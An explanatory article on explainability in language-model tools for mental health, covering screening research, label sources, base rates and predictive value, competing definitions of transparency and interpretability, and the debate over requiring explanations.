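# Explainability in Language-Model Tools for Mental Health

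## What language-model tools predict about mental health

Language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and can then categorize new text or write their own. Researchers and companies have built them into tools that estimate from a person's words whether that person is depressed, at risk of suicide or developing psychosis, and into tools that advise clinicians and patients. Explainability is a tool's ability to show why it made a prediction. One common view is that no tool should influence psychiatric care without it, because clinicians and patients cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one if they cannot see the grounds for it. The opposing view is that people can trust a tool that does well in tests, as they have trusted many drugs without knowing how they worked. Both views depend on assumptions about what the tools do and what their predictions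 are checked against.

### Tools in research and tools in use

Most of the research is on screening. A team collects posts from a site such as Reddit, or interview transcripts, and trains a model to identify which writers or speakers are depressed. Very little of this work has been used outside research. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) reviewed 201 studies that predict mental health conditions from text in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, and knew of no system among them that had entered routine care.

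Risk flags from health records are further along, although the best-known example is not a language-model tool. REACH VET, a program of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), calculates which veterans are at the highest risk of suicide so that staff can follow them up. It flagged more than 130,000 veterans between 2017 and late 2025, according to the news report *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). It uses structured data, meaning coded fields such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes its successor, which uses 650 predictors. Free text plays a smaller part. Government Executive (2025) reported that the VA's 2024 inventory of 227 AI uses includes one that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in the clinical notes of veterans in specialist care for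 post-traumatic stress disorder. Its inclusion in the inventory does not show that clinicians act on its output.

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, is the clearest case of decision support in daily use. About 40% of its local services use Limbic Access, a chatbot that takes people through self-referral, according to *Information about the technologies* from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for the NHS. The chatbot collects questionnaire scores and writes a report for the clinician that covers risk levels and likely diagnoses. NICE does not specify whether a language model makes those predictions. *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), an NHS Providers guide that Limbic supported, describes a narrower task, in which the system works out which of six anxiety questionnaires a person should fill in. The service's manual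 requires a clinician to carry out a full assessment before anyone settles on a description of the problem.

Chatbots that people consult on their own reach far more people. According to NHS Providers, 37% of adults have used one for their mental health or wellbeing, and two-thirds of those used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT or Claude. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 sought mental health advice from a chatbot in 2025. It also reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized no chatbot for mental health care. However, MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that a telephone therapy agent from Limbic, which works under a clinician's oversight, had joined an FDA pilot that exempts its participants from premarket authorization.

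A general-purpose chatbot issues no risk score, but it still has to respond to a user in crisis, and noticing the crisis may be easier than responding well. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer the user to help. The review *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* likewise finds the strongest evidence for flagging risk under human supervision, and much weaker evidence for chatbots that intervene alone. *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, a British briefing from the Centre for Mental Health (November 2026), finds an established evidence base for digital tools in general only when they are used alongside human support.

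### From a text to a prediction

Language models of the BERT family, a type Google released in 2018, dominate the screening research. When such a model is given a clinical note, a program first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so "blue" ends up with different numbers in "feeling blue" and in "a blue car". The numbers a model computes internally while processing a text are called its activations. Training determines what these numbers represent by keeping whatever helps the model predict missing words; nobody decides it in advance.

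In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) estimated suicide risk from the notes of 27,241 veterans, of whom 4,584 had died by suicide. They averaged a language model's final-layer activations over all the tokens in a note, which gave 768 numbers per note. A separate classifier, trained on notes with known outcomes, turned these numbers into a probability. They then averaged the probabilities over each patient's notes to get a score for the patient.

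Many teams use a simpler last step and train the whole network along with it, a procedure called fine-tuning. If $h$ is the list of final activations, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b$ a constant, the model's probability of depression is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and the tool flags the person when $p$ passes a chosen threshold. Anyone with access to the model can print out every number in this formula. The difficulty for explanation is that a weight of 0.3 on the 412th activation means nothing to a psychiatrist.

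The veterans' study also measured how well text predicts the outcome, using the AUROC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text alone reached 0.644 at best, and adding structured data raised the best result to 0.748. These figures are modest, but the test was hard. Levy and colleagues matched each veteran who died with living veterans whom REACH VET placed at similar risk, so the notes could help only if they contained information that the existing model had missed. They also excluded all notes from the last six days, when staff might have been recording the crisis itself.

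A generative model such as GPT has instead learned to continue a text one token at a time. Someone writes a prompt that contains the person's words and a question about them. The model computes activations for the whole prompt, and its last layer assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* gave GPT-4o mini a shortened version of the human coders' manual and eight labelled examples, and had it return a yes or no for each piece of typed text. In trial runs without the examples, the model did not clearly separate suicidal language from general signs of depression or anxiety.

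This approach is popular largely because it needs no training set. But if the prompt also includes a request for a confidence level and the model writes "85%", that figure is generated text, like the rest of the answer. It may not match any probability inside the network or the rate at which such answers are correct.

### Where the labels come from

Training a classifier and testing either kind of model both require examples paired with the right answers, called labels. The best-supported label is a clinician's diagnosis. The clinician interviews the person and checks the symptoms, their duration and their effect on daily life against the criteria in a manual, either the American *DSM* or the World Health Organization's *ICD*. This takes a professional's time for every person in the dataset.

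Questionnaires are cheaper. The PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, scores every answer from 0 to 3 and adds them up to a total between 0 and 27. Researchers commonly treat 10 or more as probable depression. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, which concerns thoughts of death or self-harm. Physical illness or a recent bereavement can push up either total, and a high score is a reason for an interview, not a substitute for one. A model that learns from PHQ labels learns, at best, to predict how somebody would fill in the form. One much-used collection of this kind, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, holds 621 interviews with US veterans and with volunteers who answered online advertisements in California. (Interview data can also contain shortcuts, cues that predict the label without being a sign of the condition.)

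The easiest way to identify people with depression is to rely on what they say about themselves online. For the 2017 eRisk competition on detecting depression early from Reddit posts, the organisers counted users as depressed if they had written something like "I was diagnosed with depression", and excluded those who only thought they had it. Bleuze and colleagues report that this produced 137 depressed users and 755 controls. Most of the controls were random users, and some had posted in the depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis, so the controls must include some depressed people who never said so. People who announce a diagnosis in public may also write differently from those who keep it to themselves, in ways that have little to do with depression.

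Psychiatry has few tests like the blood test that settles doubtful cases of diabetes, mainly because its manuals define conditions by experience and behaviour and seldom by a cause in the body. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Two patients with this diagnosis may share only one symptom, so there is no strong reason to expect the same biological process in both. Studies find average differences between depressed and non-depressed groups, for example in markers of inflammation, but the groups overlap too much for such a marker to diagnose an individual. Doctors order blood tests for depressed patients mostly to rule out other conditions, such as thyroid disease.

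Death by suicide is a more reliable label because it comes from mortality records, which Levy and colleagues could use. It is also rare, which creates a different problem.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. A clinician who sees a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right, which neither figure measures. That probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the condition is.

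Suppose a clinic runs a tool on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 80 people correctly and 180 wrongly, so only 80 of 260 flags are right, about 31%. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because the tool had nine times as many chances to make that mistake. In general, with prevalence $q$,

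$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times q}{\text{sensitivity} \times q + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - q)}$$

If 10 people in the 1,000 were depressed instead of 100, the same tool would be right in about 4% of its flags.

Machine-learning papers often report F1, which combines positive predictive value ($P$) and sensitivity ($S$) as $2PS/(P+S)$. The tool's F1 is 0.44 in the clinic above, but the same tool would have an F1 of 0.80 on a dataset with 500 depressed people and 500 others. A high F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of people in the dataset. Accuracy can also mislead, because a tool that flagged nobody in the clinic would be right about 900 people in 1,000, compared with 800 for the tool in the example.

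Whether 31% is good enough depends on what happens after someone is flagged. If a nurse asks them a few more questions, 180 unnecessary conversations may be acceptable in order to find 80 depressed people. The same 31% looks much worse if the flag goes on someone's permanent record.

Results are worse for suicide. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* covered 53 studies of machine learning in general, so most of its evidence bears on language models only indirectly. Specificity was high, at 91% to 95%, and sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%. Even so, only 6% to 17% of flags were correct at the rates of suicide and self-harm in the studies, and the estimate for low-risk populations was 0.1%. Explaining the flags does not change how many are wrong, but it might help clinicians recognise the wrong ones. Much of the practical case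 for explanations rests on that hope.

### The research record up to 2024

Bleuze and colleagues published their review in August 2026. They searched five databases for English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 that used a language model to detect a mental health condition in non-synthetic text. They screened 2,472 records and kept 201, three-quarters of which were from 2023 and 2024.

Of the 201 studies, 73.6% targeted depression. Suicide risk was next at 23.4%. Only 5.5% targeted the schizophrenia spectrum, so claims about detecting psychosis rest on far fewer studies. Social media supplied data for 66.2% of the studies, and health records for ten. Most teams had no medically affiliated author, and these teams were significantly more likely to study depression and to use social media data.

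Only 21.4% of the papers reported any demographic information about the people in their data, and 11 papers gave race, ethnicity or cultural background. Most did not state how many people their data covered. Readers cannot check for differences between groups when a paper omits these details.

Trained clinicians supplied the labels in 8.5% of the studies, though the true share may be somewhat higher because this counts only papers that specified it. Another 68.2% either used a method of their own, such as keywords or the forum a post came from, or did not explain their labels. Some papers equated depression with negative mood. Nearly all (93%) reported standard classification measures such as sensitivity or F1, but a good score often means that a model's output matched labels assigned to Reddit users by a rule of thumb. None described a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting.

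The review's literature ends in 2024, and BERT appears in 61.7% of the papers against 5% for GPT-4. Bleuze and colleagues expected newer work to change the trends only marginally, which looks doubtful for the choice of model. Lokadjaja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, followed the literature to October 2025 and found GPT-4 in 58.5% of their 41 studies. They took papers only from top-quartile journals, however, so a direct comparison is unsafe. The expectation of little change holds up better for validation. Of the 41 studies, 13 had compared a model with clinicians' assessments of real patients, and most of the others relied on written case descriptions, examination questions or social media posts. Tests on patients from elsewhere are also scarce across the wider field. Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence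 in mental health care*, examined 31 earlier reviews covering AI of all kinds. They found typical AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.88 when developers tested models on their own data, and usually lower figures when models were tested on outside patients.

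## What transparency, interpretability and explanation mean

Most of the studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed did not state how many people their data covered. Publishing that number would have been easy and useful, but it would not have helped a psychiatrist see why a model flagged a particular Reddit user. Calls for explainability often cover both information about the data and reasons for individual outputs, but a tool can come with either one without the other.

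Transparency is openness about a tool. Developers are transparent when they disclose its data, the source of its labels, its test results, its known limits and its purpose, and clinics are transparent when they tell patients that the tool plays a part in their care. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from input to output. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a model produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, distinguishes displaying a chain of causes from explaining it, because most lay users could not make sense of the chain.

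### Three cases that pull them apart

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 16 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers released the parameters from every major stage of training, along with the training data mixtures, code and test procedures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose developers also made every training dataset available for download. If a hospital built a depression tool on either model and documented its own work equally well, the tool would be about as transparent as a tool can be. Outsiders could check, for example, whether the test posts had also been in the training data. But they still could not follow how the model reached its results. Reading Instella's parameters at one per second would take about 500 years and would not explain why the tool flagged a particular person.

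A company might sell clinics a suicide-risk score that gives one point each for a past attempt, leaving hospital within the last month and living alone, and flags anyone with two points. A nurse could calculate it in her head, but the company keeps the rule secret and shows clinics only the flag. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for proprietary ones. Disclosing the rule would let clinics understand the score, but disclosure would not make a model with 16 billion parameters comprehensible.

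Real tools can be hard to classify because keeping them secret also hides how complicated they are. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) reported that Facebook protected its suicide-prediction algorithms as trade secrets. Facebook said in 2017 that the system had prompted more than 100 police visits to users' homes in one month. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It takes in more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes is equally accurate.

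In the remaining case, a tool gives a fluent reason that has nothing to do with its output. Suppose a classifier has learned to flag posts mainly by their length. Its developers add a second model, trained on explanations that people wrote for other posts, and this model writes, "The writer describes hopelessness and has withdrawn from friends." That may be true of the post, but it played no part in the flag. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses this design and concludes that its explanations are not guaranteed to match the classifier's reasoning. When one generative model produces both the prediction and the reasons, the two are more closely connected, but the reasons are still generated text, like a confidence figure of "85%" that a model writes on request.

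### How explanations differ

Some explanations describe a single prediction and others describe a model's general behaviour, and neither kind can replace the other. A model might raise its scores on average for notes that mention insomnia, but lower its score for a note that attributes the insomnia to night shifts. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, warn that clinicians may mistake one kind of explanation for the other. They cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues, who found no reliable way to tell whether an explanation is specific to the patient or reflects the model's general behaviour.

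A second distinction is between models built to be readable and models explained afterwards, usually with a separate method. Rudin objects to relying on after-the-fact explanations in high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, so an explanation needed alongside the model must be wrong for some inputs. If a simpler model used as the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, nobody knows in advance which predictions fall in the other 10%. The simpler model may also use different information to reach the same outputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her argument applies most strongly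 to approximations of this kind, and less directly to methods that examine the original model's own activations.

It is also hard to build a model that people can read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, since old people are both more often vaccinated and more at risk. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others questioned that interpretation.

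The most important distinction for mental health tools is between faithful explanations, which describe what caused the output, and plausible ones, which convince the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who mistakes it for the model's reasoning. The same applies to a clinician deciding whether to detain a patient. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would already need to understand the model.

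An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting never reflected the model's reasoning. Researchers need other tests of faithfulness, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. Since every explanation leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or type of input.

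### What developers, clinicians and patients need to know

The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued in 2024 with the agency's Canadian and British counterparts, advises fitting the information to its audience. A developer looking for faults can handle technical detail, and needs faithful explanations, especially of wrong predictions, and a view of general patterns across thousands of cases.

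A clinician who sees a flag on a patient has to decide how much weight to give it. Much of what would help is ordinary transparency about who was in the test population, how often flags are right at the clinic's own base rate, and what the tool did not read. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current offence. Judges are supposed to factor it in themselves, and many may not know that. A psychiatrist could make a similar mistake by assuming that a score reflects this morning's conversation when the tool has read only last month's notes.

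Patients need to know that a tool was involved and how the clinician interpreted its output. McCradden and colleagues argue that informed consent does not require explaining how the model works. In their view, the clinician can describe how researchers evaluated the tool and why its prediction is relevant to the recommendation. Explaining the model could even be worse for the patient if it puts knowledge of the model ahead of the justification for the clinician's judgement.

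### The TIFU framework

In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (2023), Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues tried to clarify how psychiatry uses these terms. They searched for papers on explainable AI in mental health from January 2018 to April 2022 and found 15 original studies, mostly of brain scans and survey data. Eight did not define explainability, and many papers named the method they had used instead of giving a definition.

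Joyce and colleagues propose to replace the word with understandability, which requires both transparency and interpretability. Their framework, TIFU (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability), divides a model into two steps:

$$y = g(f(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ turns it into features, and $g$ turns the features into the output $y$. They use "transparency" in a narrower, technical sense, which requires that the inputs and features either correspond to how people understand them or relate to each other in a clinically meaningful way. A patient's age and test score would qualify. Interpretability concerns $g$ and requires at least one of the following: someone can describe the computation, its parameters have a clinical meaning, or the presentation lets a user explore how outputs vary with inputs.

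Logistic regression has the same formula as the last step of a fine-tuned classifier, and it meets every condition when its inputs are familiar. Each weight $\beta$ corresponds to an odds ratio, $e^{\beta}$. A weight of 0.69 on "previous episode of depression" means that a previous episode doubles the predicted odds if the other inputs stay the same.

In a fine-tuned BERT classifier, $g$ is just as easy to describe, but the features are activations, which no clinician can name. The framework identifies $f$ as the problem, which is more precise than calling the whole model a black box. Its test for $g$ is more lenient, because a developer could pass it by letting clinicians edit a note and watch the score change, which would show only the effects of the edits they tried.

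Joyce and colleagues recommend that when researchers use opaque methods to discover which inputs predict an outcome, they then build a readable model from those inputs alone and check it on new people. When only an opaque model can extract the features, they recommend using it just for that step and leaving the decision to a readable model. Their example is a study of obsessive compulsive disorder, one version of which estimated the probability that each brain region was abnormal, then combined the results. In a text-based equivalent, a language model might rate an interview for each of the nine symptoms of depression, and a short formula might combine the ratings. A psychiatrist could then dispute the rating for guilt, but could not see how the language model had arrived at it.

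The case for understandability is stronger in psychiatry than elsewhere, Joyce and colleagues argue, because symptoms, diagnoses and causes are only loosely linked. Abnormal beliefs can occur in psychosis and in depression, and the same diagnosis can have different biological and social origins. A clinician has to infer which diagnosis $D$ best accounts for the symptoms $S$:

$$\Pr(D \mid S) \propto \Pr(S \mid D)\,\Pr(D)$$

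Even if 80% of people with psychosis have abnormal beliefs, the share of people with abnormal beliefs who have psychosis depends on how common psychosis is and on what else causes such beliefs. Similarly, the share of people flagged by a tool who have the condition depends on how common the condition is. If the tool gives only a label, the clinician cannot weigh the alternative explanations.

This is a good reason to want understandable tools, but the same looseness makes their explanations harder to check. McCradden and colleagues compare a tool for collapsed lungs with one for suicide risk. If the first highlights the patient's shoulder on an X-ray, a doctor can see the mistake at once. If the second cites "history of suicidality", nobody can verify that the history is contributing to this patient's present state. Joyce and colleagues also require a trustworthy tool to be valid and reliable,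 but their TIFU framework doesn't cover those properties, so a tool could satisfy it and still predict badly.

### Ji and colleagues' proposal, and usage that still varies

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Large Language Models in Mental Health Applications*, distinguish explainability from interpretability. For them, interpretability is an inherent characteristic of a model, explainability refers to methods for explaining it, and explanations are what users receive. They want researchers to stop calling a language model interpretable just because it can write reasons for its answers. This criticism also applied to their own work, as four of the five authors had co-written a paper that year with "interpretable mental health analysis" in its title.

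Ji and colleagues prefer models that are interpretable by design, and suggest that language models handle the conversation while readable methods handle parts of the decision. They compare these methods to the PHQ-9, where anyone can see how nine answers add up to a total. Their position is close to Joyce and colleagues' second recommendation. They argue partly from the instability of generative predictions. In one study, changing the severity word in a prompt from "any" to "some" to "very severe" shifted accuracy without a discernible pattern. This is a strong argument for auditing generative models but a weaker one for using readable models, which Ji and colleagues did not test as an alternative. Language models that are readable throughout are still a research aim. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the attempts by five design principles, such as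 aligning a model's internal units with human concepts, and lists five open challenges.

The terms still have no agreed definitions, despite both proposals. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants associated interpretability with a model's inner workings. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a 2026 review, cites a definition that instead associates explainability with those workings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the terms by scope, as the table shows.

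| Source | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Understanding how the model works | Several ideas under one name | No separate definition |
| Joyce and colleagues | Inputs and features that make clinical sense | A computation, parameters or presentation that people can follow | Replaced by understandability |
| Ji and colleagues | No separate definition | An inherent characteristic of the model | Methods for explaining a model |
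| FDA | Clear communication about a device, including its logic where available | No separate definition | How far a person can understand that logic once explained |
| *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* | No separate definition | How models operate in general | Why a model produced a specific output |

A company could meet a demand for "transparency" in the FDA's sense largely by documenting its tool's testing and intended use, while a reader of Lipton would expect a model whose workings people can follow.

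### Why this output, why this illness, why this treatment

A clinician who asks "why?" about a flagged patient may want to know why the tool produced its output, why the patient is unwell, or why a treatment would help. Writers on psychiatric AI often don't separate these questions. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* (March 2026) asks for "glass-box" models that would let psychiatrists see why a model predicts illness, and adds that deeper explainability requires addressing causality. Why a model predicts illness is a separate question from what causes the illness, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that explanation methods by default explain "the model, not the world".

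Suppose a tool reads a family doctor's letter about a 41-year-old bus driver and puts his probability of depression at 78%. Its explanation, which we assume is perfectly faithful, is that the phrase "wakes at four every morning" raised the score most, followed by "signed off work". From this, his psychiatrist knows why the tool produced 78%.

She does not know why he is unwell. His early waking might be a symptom of depression. It might also be a habit left from years of early shifts that wore him down before the depression began, or the result of a breathing disorder that disturbs his sleep and alone explains his exhaustion. Being signed off work is probably a result of the illness, but it raises the score as a cause would, because the model learned only which phrases tend to accompany the label.

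The explanation is no better as a guide to treatment. Deleting the letter's sentence about waking would lower the score but would not help the driver, and sleeping tablets might not help him much either. To find out whether they would, researchers have to compare similar patients who did and did not take them. Even knowing the cause of his illness might not be enough to choose a treatment. If his wife's death set it off, no treatment can undo that, but therapy or an antidepressant may still work. McCradden and colleagues note that clinical trials justify the use of psychiatric drugs, although nobody fully knows how the drugs work.

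Replacing the language model with a short, readable formula would not close these gaps. *Reflection on modern methods*, a 2020 paper on linear models in health research, explains that prediction and causal explanation need different procedures even when the equation is the same. Lipton describes a real model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that read the model correctly and gave them less care would have removed the reason for their low risk.

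Psychiatrists disagree about how much this counts against prediction tools. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, a set of research priorities from August 2026, holds that clinicians ultimately need models that estimate which intervention helps which patients. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) call the stronger claim that prediction without causal knowledge may be futile or even harmful overstated, since such models aim only to estimate a probability. The two positions are compatible for many uses, and the priorities paper accepts that risk prediction can aid triage. The driver's score could reasonably move him up the waiting list, but choosing between therapy and an antidepressant would require evidence about the effects of each.

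## The argument for requiring explanations, and the case against

The bus driver's psychiatrist learned from the explanation what had moved the score, but not why he was ill or what would help him. Most people who ask for explanations of such tools have a more modest purpose, which is to catch mistakes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Errors in mental health care can do serious harm.
2. Accuracy figures do not show whether a model is right for relevant reasons.
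3. Developers can obtain faithful explanations of what a model did.
4. Clinicians, patients or auditors can use those explanations to catch errors.
5. Therefore, tools should be explainable.

The first four statements are wholly or partly empirical. The fifth is a judgement about what people ought to do, and it depends on the further assumption that explanations catch errors other checks would miss, and that this benefit outweighs the expense, lost accuracy and misplaced trust. Much of the disagreement is about this assumption.

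### Errors, and right answers for the wrong reasons

McCradden and colleagues illustrate the harm with invented cases. In one, a patient arrives at a psychiatric emergency department and asks for help with suicidal thoughts. A triage model gives the patient a low score because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer them back to outpatient care. In another, a patient has let an app scan their social media for signs of suicidality. After a day of bad news, they share an article with the comment "brb, jumping off the balcony now". The app alerts their psychiatrist, who applies for a compulsory evaluation in hospital even though the patient says they don't feel suicidal.

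An explanation might have helped in the emergency department. If staff had seen that an old diagnosis lowered the score, they could have asked whether that was a good reason to send someone away. In the other case, the psychiatrist can already see which words triggered the alert. The mistake is trusting the alert over the patient's own account, and explaining the alert would not correct that.

These cases show that harm is possible, but not how common it is. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) cites two tests of models that are now several generations old. In one, ChatGPT rated suicide risk lower than mental health professionals did on the same written cases. In the other, Google's Med-PaLM 2 identified post-traumatic stress disorder with a specificity of 0.98 but a sensitivity of 0.30, so it missed seven in ten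 of the people who had it.

Accuracy measures how often a model's outputs match the labels, and a model can match them for bad reasons. Rudin recounts how researchers found that their network was relying on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the equipment, not the patient's anatomy. Recorded interviews can contain similar shortcuts. Testing the X-ray network at a hospital that used its equipment differently might have exposed the problem without any explanation, so good results on outside patients are much better evidence than good results on the developer's own data. But outside tests can share the flaws of the original labels. If two teams both count Reddit users as depressed when those users announce a diagnosis, a model that has learned how people write such announcements will do well on both datasets.

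Even a well-tested probability describes a group of people. Holm (2024), in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, points out that when a tool gives a patient a 78% chance of depression, the figure is the rate of depression among people with the same recorded features. The patient may differ from them in ways that weren't included in the tool's input. Knowing which features defined the group would help a clinician judge whether the patient belongs in it.

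Whether faithful explanations are available is a technical question, and some results from image analysis are discouraging. Rudin shows a picture of a husky in which the areas highlighted to explain the label "Siberian husky" look essentially the same as those highlighted to explain "transverse flute". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring results for untrained networks. It also cites mixed evidence on whether explanations improve people's decisions.

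### Validation first

In a 2021 article on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients. A clinician who sees an explanation of one prediction often cannot tell whether it makes sense for that patient, and falls back on intuition. Even an accurate account of how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should accept the output. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want developers to put rigorous validation first, though they accept that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour.

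*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies that the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so when an explanation method highlights a kidney, we can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney. A health record has fields such as body mass index and blood glucose, and a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds for a prediction.

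Text is somewhere in between. Words mean something to the reader, but the model works with activations, which may reflect something else. If a tool highlights "mother" in a note, a psychiatrist may think of the patient's recent bereavement. The model may instead have learned that notes mentioning a parent tend to come from the adolescent ward, where more patients had the label. Because the highlighted word is easy to read, the psychiatrist can easily settle on the wrong interpretation.

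Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between validation and explanation a false one. They argue that every tool needs thorough testing, and that whether it also needs explanations is a separate question. They suggest that explanations could save money on trials, because developers could discard a clinically implausible model before testing it on patients.

A more practical problem with putting validation first is that developers have done little of it. *AI-Based Prediction and Prevention of Psychological and Behavioral Changes in Ex-COVID-19 Patients* (2021) notes that only 6 of the 28 studies in a 2019 review of AI for mental health included external validation. The studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed also lacked rigorous clinical validation. This lack of testing does not make explanations more reliable, but developers who have not validated a tool cannot offer validation as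 a substitute for explanations.

### London's argument about accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons, so anyone who demands more of AI has to justify the difference. According to *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), London introduced this objection in 2019, and ethicists now call it the double standard argument. London also argues that preferring a less accurate model because it can be explained puts patients at risk.

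In the earlier example, a clinic has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. If it replaces a tool that has 80% sensitivity with a readable one that has 75%, it will miss five more depressed people. Explaining the flags would not help clinicians find them, because the tool did not flag them. To do so, clinicians would also have to read the reasons for 745 low scores. Explanations are better suited to reducing the 180 false alarms, which is useful but does not help anyone the tool misses.

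*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes a rejoinder from the literature that better predictions do not automatically improve patients' health. People respond differently to a tool's outputs than to their own judgements, so a slightly less accurate model that clinicians understand might lead to better decisions, though only studies of clinicians can show whether it does. Also, if clinicians do not have a readable tool, they may have no tool at all. Holm cites an estimate that general practitioners fail to diagnose depression correctly in about half of cases, so even a second-best tool could help.

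### Rudin's alternative

Rudin also thinks that people need to see a model's reasons, but in high-stakes use she would replace opaque models with interpretable ones instead of explaining them. She rejects as a myth the usual objection that interpretable models must predict less well. On structured data with meaningful features, she argues, simple and complex methods often perform about equally. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these led to significant improvements.

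Her case is strongest for tools like REACH VET, whose inputs are coded fields. Clinical notes do not come with meaningful features, so somebody has to extract them. The grid project's team extracted features from repair tickets, but a ticket is probably easier to reduce to a few features than an account of someone's despair. Ji and colleagues reported in 2023 that generative models with billions of parameters did worse at mental health classification than specialised models with millions. The largest model is therefore not always the most accurate, but the smaller models were also opaque, so the comparison does not show that a readable formula could match either.

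Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are. The milder rule would suit mental health tools well. A company selling a depression screener would have to publish how a short questionnaire or a simple formula performed on the same task, and buyers could see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model added.

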